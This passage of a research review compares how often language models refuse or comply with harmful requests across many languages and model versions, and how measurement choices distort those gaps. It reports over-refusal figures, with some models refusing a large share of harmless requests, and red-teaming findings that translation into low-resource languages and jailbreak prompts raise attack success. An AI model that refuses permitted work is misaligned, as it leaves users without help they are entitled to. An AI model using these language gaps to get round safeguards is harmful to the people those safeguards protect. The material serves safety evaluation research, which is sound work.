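The larger model had a higher ASR in 44 of 59 languages on HarmBench and in 39 of 43 on WildGuard. The biggest increases on HarmBench were not in the languages with the least text. The ASR went from 10.4% to 24.0% in Hungarian, from 11.2% to 21.5% in Croatian and from 9.4% to 19.2% in Turkish, while it fell slightly in Swahili, Hausa and Zulu.

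Greater ability may be part of the reason. On translated HarmBench requests about cybercrime, the ASR rose from 8.8% for the 8B model to 24.9% for the 70B model, and on chemical and biological requests it rose from 7.3% to 18.2%. A small model might comply with requests on these subjects but be unable to give a useful answer. Misinformation requires less expertise, and the ASR for those requests fell from 25.1% to 11.6%.

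The localized HarmBench requests showed the opposite result. Their ASR fell from 12.2% to 6.0%, going from 3.7 points above the rate for the original English requests to 2.5 points below it. The type of harm may explain this too, since local groups and events fit more naturally into misinformation requests, where the larger model did better, than into technical ones. This is a guess, because the breakdown by type of harm covers only the translated requests. On WildGuard, the gap grew for translated requests and also for localized ones, where it went from 4.4 to 6.1 points.

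The larger model also refused fewer harmless requests on average on both test sets. English was an exception on WildGuard, where the 70B model refused 41.4% of harmless requests, compared with an average of 7.5%. The model seems much more likely to refuse in English than in other languages.

### The same size, a newer version

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Its 8B model is much safer than the original 8B model. On HarmBench, the ASR on translated requests fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, and none of the 200 original English requests still succeeded. On WildGuard, the ASR fell from 10.5% to 2.8% on translated requests and from 4.3% to 0.7% on the English originals.

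Over-refusal also rose, from 10.2% to 25.1% on HarmBench and from 12.2% to 29.6% on WildGuard, so some of the gain in safety probably comes from general caution.

Measured against the English variants, the upgrade narrowed the gap in points on both test sets, but the ratios fell only on WildGuard. On WildGuard, the gap fell from 4.2 to 0.8 points, and the ratio and the odds ratio both fell from 1.7 to 1.4. On HarmBench, the gap fell from 3.3 to 1.6 points, but the ratio rose from 1.5 to 6.3 and the odds ratio from 1.5 to 6.4, because the English rate dropped to 0.3%.

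The gains were very uneven. These are the HarmBench results for selected languages, with English represented by its variants:

| Language | ASR, Apertus 8B | ASR, Apertus 1.5 8B | Over-refusal, Apertus 8B | Over-refusal, Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8% | 0.3% | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 41.0% |
| German | 7.7% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Swahili | 17.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 14.1% |
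| Amharic | 4.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Zulu | 7.7% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Hausa | 10.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Yoruba | 9.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

In Chinese and German, Apertus 1.5 almost never gives harmful answers, but it refuses more than a third of these harmless requests. In Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, it hardly ever refuses a harmless request, and its ASR is no lower than before. Whatever made the model more cautious seems to have had little effect in those three languages.

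The rates for single languages are unstable, though. In a later run of the same test, the original 8B model had an ASR of 31.8% in Amharic instead of 4.9%, and 26.7% in Yoruba instead of 9.6%. The likely reason is that the later run left out broken answers, which the first run had scored and probably counted as harmless. Compared with the later figures, Apertus 1.5 improved a great deal in Amharic and somewhat in Yoruba. The average is much more stable, at 10.3% for the original model and 2.3% for Apertus 1.5 in the later run.

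Hausa is the clearest case of a language that did not become safer when others did. Its ASR on translated requests was about 11% before and after the upgrade, whichever run is used. On localized requests, it rose to 38.6%, from 22.2% in the first run or 17.0% in the later one. There are only about 170 localized requests per language, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

The researchers also ran both versions on MultiJail. The ASR fell from 1.4% to 0.4% in the test's three high-resource languages, but only from 3.6% to 3.4% in its three low-resource languages. The counts are small, with about 30 harmful answers out of 945 in the low-resource group each time, but they suggest that the upgrade helped very little in low-resource languages on this test.

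Using a larger or newer model didn't help much once the researchers added jailbreak prompts to the localized HarmBench requests. The attack success rate was 31.8% for the original 8B model, 30.9% for the 70B model and 24.6% for Apertus 1.5 8B.

### What changed in the training of Apertus 1.5

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' technical report, describes two late stages of training. The first trained the models on preferences between answers and raised safety scores on the developers' own tests by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 points for the 70B model.

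The second stage aimed to align the 8B model with the Apertus charter, which sets out the values the project's models should follow. The developers took prompts from an English safety dataset, discarded the ready-made answers and had the model write its own during training. The 70B version of Apertus 1.5 skipped this stage, so comparing the two new models would not isolate the effect of size.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the 8B models at several points in their training. In the original Apertus, the stages after fine-tuning barely changed the ASR outside English on HarmBench, from 10.6% to 10.3%. In Apertus 1.5, the ASR fell from 6.4% to 2.3% over the same part of training, while over-refusal outside English rose from 15.3% to 23.2%. The two stages after fine-tuning therefore account for roughly half of the difference in ASR between the finished models.

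The rest came before fine-tuning. At that point, the Apertus 1.5 model already had an ASR of only 2.3% outside English and refused 34.1% of harmless requests, so its earlier training must have taught it to refuse. Many of the unfinished models' answers were too broken to score, so these figures are less certain than those for the finished models.

The results don't separate the effect of the English-only charter stage from that of the preference training. But an upgrade whose last safety stage used English prompts lowered the attack success rate in dozens of other languages. Several of the languages where it fell least have little text online.

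### Size and the gap in other open models

The other open models in the study confirm that size is a poor guide to the gap. This table lists them from smallest to largest, with the original English requests as the reference:

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
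| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |

The two smallest models have almost no gap, and the two largest have gaps in opposite directions. Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B are close in size, but their attack success rates on translated HarmBench prompts differ by more than 13 points. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on how its developer trained it to be safe than on its size.

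GPT-OSS-20B has low rates partly because it refuses so many requests, including 45.1% of the harmless ones in WildGuard. It still shows a small gap in some languages, with an ASR on HarmBench of 3.1% in Zulu and 2.3% in Amharic, compared with 0.2% on the English variants.

On average, Llama-3.3-70B fails more often in English than in other languages, but in 15 of the 59 other languages its HarmBench ASR was above the 8.0% it had on the English variants. In Yoruba it was twice as high, at 16.0%. Very low rates in languages such as Spanish (0.5%) and Dutch (0.4%) pull down the average for the other languages. The model also refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, so its low ASR there does not simply reflect an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

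Larger size appears to help more in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families than in Apertus. On translated HarmBench requests, the ASR was 3.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.4% for Qwen3.5-27B, which belong to the same release. It was 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 21.5% for Olmo 3 7B and 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B. The gap with the English variants fell from 6.0 points to −2.7 in Llama and from 20.2 to 13.5 in Olmo. But the larger Llama and Olmo models are also newer versions, so these improvements can't be attributed to size alone. The study doesn't report the smaller Qwen model's English ASR on this test.

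### Qwen and Llama on plain requests

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (November 2025) offer two cleaner comparisons, testing two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in ten languages. They class Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource, following Deng and colleagues' distinctions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid, and only unsafe answers count towards the ASR.

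These are the rates for the 200 plain HarmBench requests:

| Language | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Chinese | 12.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| German | 17.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Arabic | 15.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Turkish | 26.5% | 12.5% | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| Bengali | 44.5% | 15.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Swahili | 17.0% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 33.0% |
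| Telugu | 47.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| *Low-resource average* | 36.3% | 30.2% | 49.7% | 40.2% |

The larger Qwen model was safer in every language except Swahili, where its ASR more than doubled. The gap between the low-resource average and English grew from 24.8 to 28.2 points, and the ratio between them rose from about 3 to 15. Without Swahili, the gap would have narrowed in points, because the ASR fell by 29 points in Bengali and by 12 in Telugu.

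Better comprehension probably contributed to the rise in Swahili, as it may have for Grok in Amharic, because invalid answers don't count as harmful. The Swahili labels are also the least certain. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check samples of the answers in the other nine languages, but had not found a Swahili speaker.

Llama's gap narrowed instead, from 43.7 points in the smaller model to 26.7 in the larger one, and the ratio fell from about 8 to about 3. Part of the narrowing came from English, where the larger model gave harmful answers more than twice as often as the smaller one. But the average rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages also fell by 9.5 points, so the gap would have narrowed even if the English rate had stayed the same.

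The researchers repeated the test with the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older English collection that they translated. The larger Llama again had a smaller gap. This time the larger Qwen did too, so the result for Qwen depends on which requests are used. Its average for low-resource languages fell from 38.3% to 21.3%, while its English rate fell from 0.6% to zero. Swahili was again the exception, rising from 36.2% to 44.8%.

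Atil and colleagues also tested whether larger models are safer, and found a statistically significant difference for Llama (p = 0.04) but not for Qwen (p = 0.31). The test pools plain requests with two kinds of jailbreak prompt and measures overall safety, so it doesn't show whether size changes the gap between languages.

Shi and colleagues found that larger Qwen image-and-text models improved most in English and Chinese. Results for the text-only Qwen models only partly fit this pattern. From 7B to 14B, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell by 83% in English and 71% in Chinese, but by 65% in Bengali and 25% in Telugu. On AdvBench, however, it fell by 94% in Bengali.

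### Larger safety classifiers in African languages

Developers can also protect users with a separate model that checks a chatbot's answers. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this in ten African languages. The researchers started with questions on sensitive subjects from 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. AI models used these questions to write safety rules and conversations in which an assistant either followed the rules or broke them. The researchers then machine-translated the rules and conversations and discarded poor translations.

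Each model had to decide whether the assistant had broken a rule. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines how many violations a model caught with how many of its alarms were correct. The table compares sizes within families, first with everything in English and then with both the rules and the conversations in African languages:

| Family and sizes | English, smaller | English, larger | African languages, smaller | African languages, larger |
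|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 70B | 96.2 | 98.5 | 69.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, 8B and 32B | 98.0 | 98.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | 98.5 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B and 120B | 97.3 | 95.1 | 78.3 | 52.0 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that larger models do better in African languages and describe size as a "multilingual safety buffer". The best score, 80.6, came from the largest model they tested, DeepSeek's 671B. But within model families, the results support this conclusion only for Llama and Qwen, and the larger Llama is also a newer version. In both GPT-OSS families, the 120B model did worse than the 20B model, especially in African languages.

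The researchers suggest that intensive safety training made the large Safeguard model too dependent on English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary GPT-OSS model also got worse with size, and it didn't have the additional Safeguard training.

Even where size helped, it didn't help all languages equally. The models misjudged 44% of the conversations in Nyanja (another name for Chichewa) and 42% in Luganda, compared with 32% in Zulu and 24% in Swahili. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test items, and translation errors could have added to the mistakes in any of these languages.

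Recognizing harm is a different task from refusing to cause it. A classifier judges whether a finished conversation breaks a rule. A chatbot has to detect the harm in a request and then decline, which depends on whether it was trained to refuse in the language of the request. It may be able to label a request as harmful when asked, yet still answer it. A higher F1 score in Nyanja would therefore make a model a better filter for other models' answers, but wouldn't necessarily lower its own ASR.

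The results for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B also affect how far the MSafeTemp figures can be trusted, because it was the judge in that study. It scored 52.0 with rules written in African languages. With English rules and African-language conversations, which is probably closer to how Neuwinger and colleagues used it, it scored 81.5, still well below its 95.1 in English. The Apertus results for Hausa and Yoruba are therefore less certain than those for German or Chinese.

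## Can the way safety is measured hide or create a gap?

Yes, the choice of which answers to count as unsafe can even reverse the gap. One model looks 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English if researchers count only harmful answers, but 5 points less safe if they count every answer that isn't a refusal. Errors in translation, in the choice of requests and in judging usually have smaller effects. But several leading models now have measured gaps of less than a point, so even small errors matter.

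### When a model doesn't understand the request

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* provides the clearest evidence on comprehension. The researchers gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language labelled a sample of about 120 answers from each model, judging separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

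Aya 101, a Cohere model that covers 101 languages, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba. Its ASR was lower in Yoruba because it understood only 28% of the requests, compared with 68% in English. It refused none of the Yoruba requests. If it gave harmful answers only to requests it understood, it answered almost nine in ten of those harmfully in both languages.

The last column of this table shows what the gap between Yoruba and English would be under the rule in *Minionese*, which counts everything except a refusal as a successful attack. A negative number means that the model looks safer in Yoruba:

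| Model | Understood in Yoruba | ASR in English | ASR in Yoruba | Gap in points | Gap in points, counting all non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 28% | 60% | 25% | −35 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 34% | 11% | −23 | +21 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 13% | 1% | −12 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 13% | 6% | −7 | +14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 16% | 31% | +15 | +38 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 72% | 18% | 41% | +23 | +46 |

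Four of the six models look safer in Yoruba by the first count, and none do by the second. Treating deflections as safe understates the gap, and treating them as successful attacks overstates it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the four whose lower ASR in Yoruba might reflect real protection, because it understood nearly all the requests and refused 55% of them. Even that 7-point difference could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

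The comprehension labels also have problems. The raters judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the raters may have treated many refusals as a lack of understanding. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests, but the raters judged that it understood only 8%. It sometimes repeated the request word for word, which could count as harmful if the request contained abuse. The figure of nine in ten for Aya is therefore only a rough estimate.

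Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *XL-SafetyBench*, a test covering ten countries. They counted irrelevant or incoherent replies (deflections) separately from refusals. Among 27 models they class as local, those with a lower ASR tended to deflect far more (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly arithmetic, because the shares of harmful answers, refusals and deflections add up to 100%, so a model that seldom refuses can only have a low ASR if it deflects a lot.

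### How better comprehension can raise the ASR

If a model has to understand a request to answer it harmfully, its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests it understands multiplied by the share of those it answers harmfully. Suppose an old version understands 30% of requests in some language and answers 60% of those harmfully, for an ASR of 18%. If a new version understands 90% and answers 30% of those harmfully, its ASR is 27%. The ASR has risen even though the new version is half as likely to give a harmful answer to a request it understands.

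The two Llama models in the Yoruba study may be a real example. From Llama 3.1 8B to the larger and newer Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR in English fell from 34% to 16%. In Yoruba, comprehension rose from 8% to 31%, and the ASR rose from 11% to 31%. The gap (Yoruba minus English) therefore went from −23 points to +15. Even so, the upgrade probably didn't remove any protection in Yoruba, because neither model refused a single Yoruba request in the sample.

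This is a problem for any comparison of model versions that reports only the ASR, because a rise could mean either that safety training got worse or that the model learned the language. A developer would need to respond differently to each.

### Mistranslated requests

Translation can also change a request's meaning before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali compare all 315 English requests in MultiJail with their translations. Of the 945 pairs, 40 got one of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale and another 66 had notable faults, a total of 11%, even though native speakers had made the translations. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

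Mistranslation probably made the safety gap between languages look slightly wider in MultiJail. A mistranslated request can sound harmless, which makes models more likely to answer it. The language then looks safer than it is if the judge recognizes that the answer is harmless too, but less safe if the judge marks it as harmful. The second error seems to have been more common in MultiJail, where models answered badly translated requests unsafely more often than the English versions would suggest. In the worst Bengali example, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming the car up, and 57% of the answers still counted as unsafe.

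The effect on the overall rates was small. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were in particular languages. Severe errors were rare, and each request was only one of 315 in the test. Even the question about warming up a car added only about 0.2 percentage points to the Bengali ASR.

No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese translations, so the researchers relied on automatic quality scores for those languages. In the three languages where they could check, these scores agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings. Relying on them could therefore hide a stronger link between translation quality and safety. But the native speakers' ratings showed an even weaker link than the automatic scores did, so there's no clear sign that better ratings would change the result.

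An accurate translation can still be a poor test. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests that were unusually hard for models in their language, and in 12 they found either a concept foreign to their culture, such as a US Social Security number, or a change in tone that made the request seem less threatening. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal example from a joint test by public bodies from several countries. One request was meant to test whether models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers, and that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

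### Requests that were never harmful

Some requests in MultiJail are fairly innocent even in English, such as one about how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card. Zhang and colleagues counted 45 such requests out of 315, based on ratings by GPT-5.2.

These harmless requests can distort the measured gap in two ways. If the judge counts helpful answers to them as safe, they add almost no harmful answers in any language, so the measured gap shrinks. A gap of 10 points on the other 270 requests would become about 8.6 points on the full set. If the judge marks helpful answers as harmful, a model that is more cautious in one language will look safer in that language, even though it is only less useful. Zhang and colleagues found no link between how harmless a request looked and how much harder it was in other languages, so the harmless requests don't seem to have affected some languages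 more than others.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. In their view, a measured ASR estimates something more general, just as survival in a clinical trial estimates survival among all similar patients. Comparing two ASRs is informative if two conditions hold.

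Comparing two rates fairly depends on two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival among a new drug's users with three-year survival among everyone else would be a poor way to judge the drug. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate measures what it is supposed to. Here, that requires requests that are really harmful and a judge that recognizes harmful answers. Statistical significance can't establish either condition, because it only deals with chance.

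Comparisons often fail the coherence condition because the two sides get different numbers of tries. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for an older one, but the new method got 392 tries at each request and the older one got a single try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. GPT-4's 79% in 2023 has a milder form of this problem, because it comes from four tries per request, compared with one in English.

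Even when each language gets the same number of tries, the way successes are counted can create a gap. Suppose a model always answers 10% of English requests harmfully and always refuses the rest. In Javanese, it has a 10% chance of answering any request harmfully on each try. With one try per request, the attack success rate is 10% in both languages. If one success in ten tries is enough, the rate is still 10% in English but 65% in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied most between tries in low-resource languages, so counting any success across many tries will tend to widen the gap. That may be the right way to measure what a persistent attacker could get, but it doesn't measure what a person who asks once would experience.

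### How judges change the gap

Chouldechova and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

measured ASR = (share of harmful answers caught × true ASR) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true ASR))

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it measures an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can therefore still create a false gap between them if it makes different types of errors on each.

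The same formula applies when comparing two languages. A judge that misses more harm in Yoruba than in English makes the gap look smaller, while one that wrongly flags more safe responses in Yoruba makes it look larger. The human labels that Akinode and colleagues collected suggest that missed harm is the bigger problem in African languages.

Vij and colleagues found that their automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Japanese has plenty of training text, so that alone doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. The most common cause of disagreement was answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often rated as safe. This lowers the measured attack success rate (ASR) most in the languages where models answer that way most often.

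A judge that is equally good in every language can still create a false trend. Suppose it always catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and an upgrade cuts the true ASR to a tenth in both languages:

| | True ASR, old version | Measured ASR, old version | True ASR, new version | Measured ASR, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 22% | 2% | 6.7% |
| Second language | 60% | 56% | 6% | 10.1% |
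| Gap as a ratio | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The measured ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5, even though the true ratio hasn't changed. The new version gives so few harmful answers that false alarms make up most of its measured ASR in English. As models become safer, researchers therefore need more accurate judges to measure the ratio as well as before.

A judge can also misjudge one version of a model more often than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this error with other models. An upgrade that changes only a model's style could therefore change its measured ASR.

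*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that most relied on a single judge, without a second to guard against these errors, and that researchers tended to trust the judge's verdicts too much.

### A model that separates the causes

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the reasons for unsafe answers with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam designers use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of results. Here the AI models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is:

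P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73% and 2.2 into 90%. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safe the AI model is in general |
| δ (delta) | The AI model's own advantage in this language, or its deficit if negative |
| β (beta) | How hard it is to answer the request safely in English |
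| γ (gamma) | How much harder this language is than English for AI models in general |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer AI models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

In an invented example, a request has α = 1 and β = 0, and an AI model has θ = 2.2. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2.2), or 90%, so the ASR on requests like this one is 10%. In Swahili, γ = 1.5, τ = 0.2 and δ = −0.5. The model's side of the formula is then 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, and the difficulty is 0 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. The difference is 0, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(0), or 50%, and the ASR is also 50%.

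Now compare two possible upgrades. One makes the model safer in general by raising θ by 1, and the other fixes part of its weakness in Swahili by raising δ by 1:

| | Old version | θ raised by 1 | δ raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR in English | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| ASR in Swahili | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| Gap in points | 40 | 23 | 17 |
| Gap as a ratio | 5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Gap as an odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 3.3 |

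Both upgrades help Swahili speakers equally, but only the second changes the odds ratio. The reason is clearest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The log-odds of a harmful answer are α(β − θ) in English and α(β + γ + τ − θ − δ) in Swahili. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the language gap:

gap in log-odds = α(γ + τ − δ)

The model's general safety, θ, no longer appears in the formula. The values of α, γ and τ depend only on the request and the language, so they are the same for both versions of the model. The gap on this scale can differ between the versions only if δ changes.

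The gap in percentage points can change a lot while δ stays the same. With an odds ratio of 9, the gap is 40 points when the English ASR is 50%, 50 points when it is 25%, and 23 points when it is 4%. If a very unsafe model steadily improves overall, its gap in points will first widen and then narrow, even if its developer does nothing specific to Swahili.

### Applying the model to real upgrades

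This gives a simple check on the upgrades that researchers have measured. We can apply the change in the log-odds of the English ASR to the other languages and compare the predicted ASRs with the observed ones.

Akinode and colleagues measured a fall in the English ASR from 16.5% for GPT-4o to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The same change in log-odds would take the average for African languages from 23.5% to 8.7%, close to the measured 9.3%. General improvement is therefore enough to explain why the gap in percentage points halved, and there is no sign that African languages caught up beyond that. For harm in text, the same calculation from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL predicts an ASR of 26% outside English and Chinese, but Shi and colleagues measured 35.7%, so those languages did fall behind.

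The check is only approximate, because the formula applies to one request at a time and a published ASR is an average over many. Suppose half the requests have an English ASR of 50% and the other half 1.8%, and the log-odds of success are 1 higher in Swahili for every request. The odds ratio of the averages is 1.8. If θ rises by 2, the ratio becomes 2.5, although δ hasn't changed. Small changes in the odds ratios of published averages therefore don't prove that a language's gap with English narrowed or widened. A more exact comparison would fit the statistical model to the individual answers from both versions together.

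### What the fitted model found

When Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to their 1.9 million answers, GPT and Claude models mostly had negative values of δ, so they were less safe outside English than expected from their general safety. Grok and DeepSeek models showed the opposite. Grok's non-reasoning versions also had the lowest general safety, which fits the earlier finding that Grok's gap reversed because its protection in English was poor.

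Much of the difficulty lay in particular combinations of request and language. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ. The highest values were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination, and in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages. If two model versions are tested on different requests, τ no longer cancels out, and the gap can change even if the models behave identically.

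The statistical model doesn't solve the problem of comprehension. It leaves out answers that the judge scored as invalid and assumes they are missing at random, but invalid answers are more likely in languages that an AI model handles poorly. It also can't distinguish refusals that reflect understanding from those that don't, so an AI model that understands little Javanese could appear to have an advantage in it.

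The prediction model also does better on a new language than on a new family of AI models. When the researchers left out a language, it scored 0.875 for that language, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they left out a family, it scored 0.834, slightly worse than simply looking up how other families had handled each request in each language (0.863). So a developer can't use it to work out how safe a new AI model will be in Swahili without testing that model.

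### What a sound comparison of versions would need

To find out whether an upgrade narrowed the gap, researchers should give both versions the same requests in every language, with the same settings and number of tries. Native speakers should check that each request is accurately translated and still harmful. They should also label a sample of answers from both versions in every language, including English. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system it judges, and a multilingual test should also report it separately for each language.

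One try per request isn't enough. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the main difference between safer and less safe models accounted for 24% of the variation in the answers with one try, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. They chose ten to balance reliability against cost. Repeated tries make the result for each request more reliable, but they can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of requests.

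The results should give separate rates for harmful answers, refusals and deflections, to show whether a change in attack success rate (ASR) came with a change in comprehension. They should also give the underlying rates and the gap between languages, both in percentage points and as an odds ratio. The odds ratio helps show whether a language gained more than the model's general improvement would explain.

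## Why does safety training carry over to some languages better than others?

Models can often detect harm in a less-supported language, but the signal is too weak to make them refuse. In the least-supported languages, such as Yoruba and Amharic, they can barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A shortage of safety data in those languages probably contributes, although in one early experiment a model's protection was still uneven after it was given equal amounts of data in every language. Some harms are specific to a place, and a model may not recognize them in any language.

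These explanations predict different effects of scaling. If a model fails because it knows too little Yoruba, a larger one that learns more Yoruba should be safer. If it understands harmful requests but hasn't learned to refuse them in Yoruba, a larger model might only answer them more capably.

### Too little safety data, or too little text?

Developers do most safety training in English, so the obvious explanation is a lack of examples in other languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Language Barrier* by training a model on the same safety data in ten languages. They used a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. For the data, they machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English collection of better and worse answers. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian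 and Urdu, as classified by a large translation project.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on all ten languages and then continued with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version. Their measure differs from the usual attack success rate (ASR) because it leaves out irrelevant answers:

| Model | Harmful share of relevant answers, high-resource | Harmful share, low-resource | Gap in points | Gap as a ratio |
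|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 | 1.04 |
| After fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 | 1.23 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 | 1.18 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 | 1.60 |

Before safety training, the model was unsafe in every language, with hardly any gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning then lowered the share of harmful responses by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 9.8 points in low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language helped neither group.

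Shen and colleagues attributed the gap to pre-training, although it appeared during safety training. They had balanced the safety data across languages, so they reasoned that the model had learned too little of the low-resource languages in pre-training to benefit from that data. Results from their reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, support this explanation. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing.

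In a more direct test, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pre-training on multilingual text. The harmful share was 2.4 points lower for both high- and low-resource languages, so the model was slightly safer but the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

The experiment also balanced the amount of safety data across languages but not its quality, because machine translation is usually worse in low-resource languages. Quality can matter a lot. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

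The comparison also depends on excluding irrelevant answers from the ASR. Llama 2 Chat gave relevant answers to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Counted over all requests, its ASR would be roughly 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, which reverses the gap. The experiment therefore shows how often the model's relevant answers are harmful, not how often speakers of each language receive harmful help.

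Safety training may also carry over to languages it doesn't use. The upgrade to Apertus 1.5 8B, whose last stage was only in English, suggested this. But the upgrade did little in Hausa and Zulu, which fits the idea that a model has to know a language fairly well before safety training carries over to it.

### A weaker preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, looked for the weakness in the probabilities a model gives to different answers. They took a harmful request with one safe and one unsafe answer, and calculated how much more probable the model found the safe one. They call this the reward gap:

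reward gap = (1/|s|) log P(s | x) − (1/|u|) log P(u | x)

Here x is the request, s is the safe answer and u is the unsafe one. P is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and |s| and |u| are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by length is necessary because every extra token makes an answer less probable, and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

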